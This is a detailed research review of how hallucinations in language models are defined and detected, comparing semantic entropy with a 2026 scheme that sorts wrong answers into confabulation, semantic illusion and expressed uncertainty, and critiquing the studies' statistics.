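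The first part reflects the average disagreement and the second its spread, which Chakrabarti calls risk. At the start of the first false claim, both the risk and the entropy of the model's own token probabilities jumped. The entropy fell halfway back in less than one token, while the risk took three to five. Chakrabarti argues that detectors based only on the model's own probabilities, including semantic entropy, can't detect this remaining risk.

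The timing only partly supports the explanation. In a later experiment, Qwen3 8B wrote roughly one claim every 30 tokens, so an increase that halves every four or five tokens would have almost disappeared by the next claim.

In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3 8B's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but its errors clustered more. Errors would also cluster if an answer moved on to a topic the model knew less about, so the clustering doesn't prove that one mistake caused the next.

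Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing, using a larger model to reduce the risk without changing the average disagreement. With the best setting, the share of false claims in the rest of Qwen3 8B's answers fell from 35% to 13%. Across six models from three families, the reductions ranged from 35% to 74%. Increasing the risk didn't help in the four models where the test worked as intended, which supports the idea that risk matters. But Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen tests used only about 20 answers per model.

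A second version of the experiment changed only the text between two consecutive false claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is weaker evidence because every pair was selected for having a false second claim, so regenerating those claims would have produced some true ones even if the change had no useful effect.

#### What the entropy scores measured

The *Nature* biography experiment scored each claim using GPT-4's answers to direct questions about it. Chakrabarti's claim-level score instead used 25 complete answers to the original prompt. DeBERTa classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy over those three groups, with a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

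The model wrote these 25 answers from scratch, so its earlier mistake can't have caused it to repeat a falsehood in them. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that most of the new answers never mention the claim.

Suppose that ten of the 25 answers say Verrall went to McGill, five name another university and ten don't mention his education. The entropy is 1.05. If only one answer names the Montreal professor and the other 24 don't mention him, the entropy is 0.17, about the same as Qwen3 8B's average for following false claims. This score is low because 24 answers leave the professor out, so it doesn't show that the answers agree the claim is true. Direct questions would avoid this problem. They might still miss the error if the prompt included the earlier false claim, but the preprint didn't test that.

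The lower average for later false claims doesn't show how well semantic entropy detects them, because a detector has to separate false claims from true ones and Chakrabarti gives no corresponding averages for true claims. Suppose the first false claims average 0.26 and the first true claims 0.16, while later false claims average 0.17 and later true claims 0.07. The gap is the same in both positions, so semantic entropy might work equally well in both if the threshold took position into account. With a single threshold for the whole answer, it would miss more of the later errors.

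The comparison may also partly reflect the subjects of the answers. Each answer has at most one first false claim but can have many later ones, so answers about subjects that a model knows poorly contribute more to the average for later claims. New answers about those subjects may be less likely to mention the same details. Comparing first and later false claims within the same answer would reduce this problem.

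Chakrabarti, the preprint's only author, doesn't claim to have built a better detector and leaves a direct comparison with existing methods for later work. No human checked a sample of Claude's labels. The entropy results come only from models of up to 8 billion parameters, run with their reasoning mode off, so they are weak evidence about how semantic entropy would perform on long answers from the much larger models in use by late 2026.

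## A 2026 redefinition of confabulation and what it counts

The 2024 definition of confabulation excludes errors that a model repeats in every sample. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, proposed a definition that includes many of those errors but excludes the Sotorasib example that the *Nature* paper used to explain the word. The new definition is part of a scheme for classifying wrong answers. Yarin Gal, one of the *Nature* paper's four authors, also co-authored the 2026 paper, which doesn't cite the 2024 one.

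### Three labels for a wrong answer

The scheme starts with a question that a model has answered wrongly. Kim and colleagues ask it again in many equivalent ways. They reword the question, change the accompanying instruction, and change the decoding settings, such as the temperature. None of these changes may add a hint. The question then gets one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion (SI) means that at least one reply is right.
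- Expressed uncertainty (UNK) means that no reply is right, but in at least one the model says that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- Confabulation (CF) means that every reply is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

Only SI and CF count as hallucinations, because Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer. By "confident" they mean only that the text doesn't express uncertainty. They treat UNK separately because readers have no reason to check a confident error, whereas "I don't know" warns them.

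Expressed uncertainty is different from the uncertainty that semantic entropy estimates. A model that names ten different proteins in ten samples, each time without hedging, has the maximum semantic entropy but has expressed no uncertainty.

Each label applies to a question rather than to a single reply, which has some odd results. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers one rewording correctly, the formal definition makes this an SI, and therefore a hallucination, although the original reply was not a confident error. If the model instead answers the original question wrongly and confidently, but replies "I don't know" to one rewording and never answers correctly, the label is UNK, so the confident error does not count as a hallucination. Checking first whether the original reply expressed uncertainty would avoid both problems.

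The scheme also works only when the right answer is known. It can therefore sort errors after a test, but unlike semantic entropy, it can't warn a user about a model's answer to a new question.

### The argument over the word

Kim and colleagues chose "confabulation" for its medical meaning. They cite clinical work going back to 1972, which links confabulation to brain damage and describes patients as highly confident in their false accounts. They see a similar situation in language models when a fact is missing from the training data, for instance because it is too recent, or when it is present but the model has not learned it properly. In both cases, they expect the model to stay wrong however someone words the question.

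The clinical meaning of confabulation supports the link with missing knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether the false answers should stay the same. A patient with a memory gap could tell the same false story every day or a new one each time. Kim and colleagues allow for both, since CF replies may differ as long as they are all wrong.

The term "semantic illusion" (SI) comes from research on how people understand language. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. The analogy works well when something in a question draws a model towards a wrong answer. It works less well when nothing in the question is misleading and the model picks at random between two answers, yet this case still gets the SI label if the model picks the right answer even once.

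Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, cite the *Nature* paper for "confabulations" as an existing name for random but plausible errors. They call these errors "randomness" instead, to avoid describing models in human terms or making claims about what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues had acknowledged a similar objection to "hallucination" in 2024 and agreed that such metaphors need care.

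### Arbitrary answers and missing knowledge

The *Nature* paper describes confabulations both as arbitrary errors and as the result of missing knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) combines the two, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers.

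Kim and colleagues keep the idea of missing knowledge but test for it by checking whether any reply is right, rather than whether the replies disagree. The table applies both definitions to examples from the *Nature* paper.

| | At least one answer is right | No answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The answers differ in meaning | Sotorasib, with G12C (right) and G12D (wrong). 2024: confabulation. 2026: semantic illusion. | STARD10, with four different functions, none matching the reference. 2024: confabulation. 2026: confabulation. |
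| The answers all mean the same | The right answer every time. Not an error under either definition. | A common misconception. 2024: not a confabulation. 2026: confabulation. |

The two definitions give opposite results for Sotorasib and the misconception but the same result for STARD10, so the 2026 definition is not simply the reverse of the 2024 one.

These placements rest on very few answers. If someone reworded the STARD10 question 30 times, LLaMA 2 might reply "a lipid transfer protein" once, which would make the error an SI. A misconception might also persist across every seed but disappear with rewording. It would then be an SI in the 2026 scheme and arguably a confabulation in the 2024 sense, because wording can be an irrelevant detail. Farquhar and colleagues suggested extending their method to rephrased questions, which would help detect such cases.

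The CF label covers both errors that semantic entropy should find and errors it can't. Suppose semantic entropy flags 80% of the CF errors that vary across samples, like the STARD10 one, and none that stay the same. It will then catch 48 of 100 CF errors if 60 of them vary, but only 16 if 20 vary. A CF detection rate is therefore little use for judging semantic entropy unless researchers also report how much the wrong answers varied.

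### What the labels counted

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without any source text, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with answers that are easy to check. They labelled the wrong answers in two ways. The first used three different instructions that all asked for just the answer. The second added a fourth that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

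They then tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each one only the original question. Neither the main list nor the appendix includes semantic entropy. The most similar methods listed are SelfCheckGPT and one that looks for contradictions between a model's own statements.

The table shows how the wrong answers divided between the labels, with ten rewordings per question, and the average number missed by seven uncertainty-based detectors.

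| Label | Share, answer-only instructions | Missed | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 0.36 | 34.2% | 0.04 | 50.4% |
| SI | 0.62 | 35.6% | 0.64 | 35.9% |
| UNK | 0.02 | 22.9% | 0.32 | 30.8% |
| All wrong answers (calculated) | 1.00 | 34.8% | 1.00 | 34.8% |

The last row doesn't appear in the paper. It weights each miss rate by the share of answers with that label.

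The total miss rate was the same whether or not "I don't know" was allowed, because the detectors ran on the same original questions and only the labels changed. The detectors missed a much larger share of CF when "I don't know" was allowed because the fourth instruction moved most of the easier errors out of CF, leaving a small group that they missed half the time.

#### Confident errors under the UNK label

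This relabelling creates a problem for one of the paper's main conclusions. Kim and colleagues report that the detectors gave their highest average scores to UNK answers, and they treat this as a failure because UNK is not a hallucination. But most UNK answers in the second version expressed no uncertainty in reply to the original question.

UNK's share rose by 0.30, and those errors must have come from CF, because a question with one right reply remains an SI however many replies the researchers add. An error is labeled CF only if every reply, including the first, is wrong and confident. So at least 0.30 of the 0.32 were confident wrong answers to the original question. A user who received one of those answers would have wanted a warning, so the detectors deserve credit for finding more than two thirds of them.

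The same change gives some support to the 2024 claim about missing knowledge. At least 83% of the original CF errors (0.30 out of 0.36) were on questions where the model replied "I don't know" at least once when the instruction allowed it. Under the answer-only instructions, the detectors also scored CF errors higher on average than SI errors (0.54 against 0.43). Both results suggest that many CF errors were guesses, as with STARD10, rather than stable misconceptions. The 4% that stayed in CF are probably more like the confident repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

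Counting the meaning clusters among the CF answers would test this directly. It would also help to know how often the fourth instruction produces "I don't know" for questions the model usually gets right. If that happens often, one such reply is poor evidence that the model lacks the answer.

#### A wide spread and a small remainder

Miss rates varied widely between detectors. With "I don't know" allowed, their standard deviation across the seven methods was 33.5 percentage points for CF and 24.9 for SI. The standard errors of the two averages are about 13 and 9 points, and the gap between the averages is 14.5 points. Because the same detectors produced both averages, the gap between each detector's two miss rates would be better evidence than these separate spreads. The size of this CF group also matters, since it would include only about 40 of every 1,000 wrong answers.

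With the answer-only instructions, the seven detectors missed slightly fewer CF errors than SI errors. The full set of methods detected CF about 6% less often than SI in that version, but the larger gap appears only in the small group that remains when the model can say it doesn't know.

The label shares are not estimates of how often these errors happen in general, because Kim and colleagues built their dataset to study the categories and both models are small by late-2026 standards.

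### One right answer is enough

The number of errors classified as CF depends on how many times the researchers ask each question. More attempts can turn a CF into an SI, but never the reverse, because a right answer still counts even if later replies are wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the CF share as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach.

Their full set of tests has 30 rewordings, three answer-only instructions and five decoding settings, or 450 replies per question. They recommend a smaller version for other researchers, with about ten rewordings and little or no randomness in the sampling. With three instructions, ten rewordings give 30 replies per question. The next table shows how likely a model is to give at least one right answer by luck, assuming the replies are independent.

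| Chance that one reply is right | At least one right in 30 replies | At least one right in 450 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 36% |
| 1% | 26% | 99% |
| 5% | 79% | almost 100% |

These figures overstate the effect because real replies aren't independent, and the same rewording often gets the same answer under different settings. Even so, a model that can only narrow the answer to 100 names, and guesses among them, could easily receive a label meant to indicate accessible knowledge.

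Kim and colleagues checked how stable the labels were by comparing those based on a few rewordings with those based on all 30. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Ten rewordings gave a kappa of about 0.8. The proportion of CF errors that became SI levelled off at around 18% to 24%. For Llama, the labels agreed 85% of the time across conditions, although the exact text matched only 34% of the time.

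This is good evidence that ten rewordings give nearly the same labels as 30. It can't show that 30 are enough, because the smaller sets came from the same 30, so agreement has to be perfect once all are included. The researchers also checked that the rewordings hadn't given away the answer. On average, a rewording barely changed the probability the model assigned to the right answer, for both CF and SI.

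#### Counting how often the answers agree

Even among SI errors, right answers were usually rare. For the median SI question, Gemma was right in 17% of the variants and Llama in 13%, so many of these errors would look consistent to anyone who asked a few times.

The Welsh town question from Orgad and colleagues is an extreme case, in which the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the right answer once. If 30 rewordings of the question produced the same counts, the error would be an SI, even though nearly every user would get the same wrong answer.

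Ganesh and colleagues use a rule that one lucky answer can't overturn. They measure the chance that two randomly chosen prompts get the same answer:

$$SC = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of prompts and $n_a$ is the number that get answer $a$. In their main tests, they call a question "prompt-sensitive" if this score is below 0.8. The Caerleon counts give 0.93, so the error is persistent. A six-to-four split between G12C and G12D gives 0.47, which counts as randomness whether or not the first answer was right.

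The threshold of 0.8 is also a choice, but it is based on how often the model gives each answer rather than on a single reply. Kim and colleagues already calculate the proportion of correct replies for each question. Publishing that proportion with the label would let readers distinguish a question the model answered correctly once in 450 replies from one it answered correctly 200 times.

Ganesh and colleagues applied their rule to 16 models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that errors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were mostly persistent, while errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT were much more random. Two Llama models both got about 35% of Med-HALT right, but when the prompt was changed, one model's answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions and the other's on 31%. These results support the 2024 paper's idea that wrong answers can come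 from different kinds of failure even when accuracy is similar.

They also tested four simple detectors on three of the benchmarks and concluded that these detect consistency, not correctness. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six of the 12. The detectors therefore tracked consistency more closely than correctness, but "not correctness" is too strong. They didn't test semantic entropy, and results from multiple-choice questions may not apply to free text.

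### Whether a persistent error means missing knowledge

Kim and colleagues describe CF as a sign that knowledge is "absent or inaccessible", since nobody can tell which from the replies alone. But they say that CF errors probably need external knowledge or retraining, while simple changes to the prompt or decoding can fix SI. That advice is right only if there are few other ways to reach the knowledge.

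Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the source text that preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, and two reversed it, as when "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" becomes "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

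The most capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Reasoning let the models designed for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

These recall failures differ from CF. A model that usually gets one question out of four wrong fails the test for knowing the fact, although many such errors would be SI in the scheme of Kim and colleagues. But the results show that a model can store a fact and still have trouble answering a plain question about it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model encoded an answer perfectly but was highly unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

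Notably, Kim and colleagues did not test reasoning. Their answer-only instructions ask for a short answer, and one forbids an explanation. Asking the model to reason first would add no facts, so their definition seems to allow it. It would probably turn some CF errors into SI, but how many is hard to predict for models as small as theirs. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% for the smallest model to 23% for the largest, so missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for errors in small models than in large ones.

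#### What correction methods can show

The best argument for separating CF from SI is that correction methods work differently on them. With the answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the SI errors they had detected, but only 3.9% of the CF errors. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because the methods never used the rewordings or the labels.

The comparison still favors SI by design. The median SI question gets a right answer in about 13% to 17% of variants, so asking again would correct some of these errors, whereas it would correct almost none of the CF errors because the model has already failed those questions on every attempt. Researchers would need to compare a method with asking the question again to show that it does more than draw another answer.

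Methods that add external knowledge are less open to this objection. They corrected about 20% of CF errors, far more than the other approaches, but still corrected SI errors more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often didn't contain the missing fact. If so, the low figure reflects poor retrieval as well as the type of error. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval reduced errors overall but turned many persistent errors into random ones, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

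### How other researchers use the terms

Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on text-based hallucination from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They included only papers with "hallucination" in the title. The review does not cover the *Nature* paper because it appeared in a journal.

| Definition of hallucination | Papers |
|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 (35%) |
| Any factual error | 36 (40%) |
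| Output that doesn't match a source | 19 (21%) |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 (4%) |

The review supports the complaint that researchers use one word for several things. It is less convincing on how many of them rely on uncertainty. Kim and colleagues write that 77% of the methods treat hallucination and uncertainty estimation uniformly or use uncertainty as a proxy, but their table lists only 11 papers (12%) that use it as a proxy. Most of the 77% are papers that treat all errors alike or that Kim and colleagues had already set aside because of how the papers define hallucination. Papers in either group need not use uncertainty estimation.

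Few of the papers checked whether rewording the prompt would fix an error before turning to outside information. The table classes 48 papers as needing new knowledge, at least in part, and 41 of those as not having tested different prompts. However, "not tested" includes papers for which the test wasn't applicable. Several of the 41 introduce benchmarks or examine summaries and translations, so it would be unfair to assume they all missed an easy solution.

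The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new scheme. All but one said hallucination should be separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had made that separation. The sample was small and voluntary, though agreement this strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 24 respondents agreed less on how to divide hallucinations. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. Fewer than 13 chose sensitivity to the prompt, which the rewording test measures.
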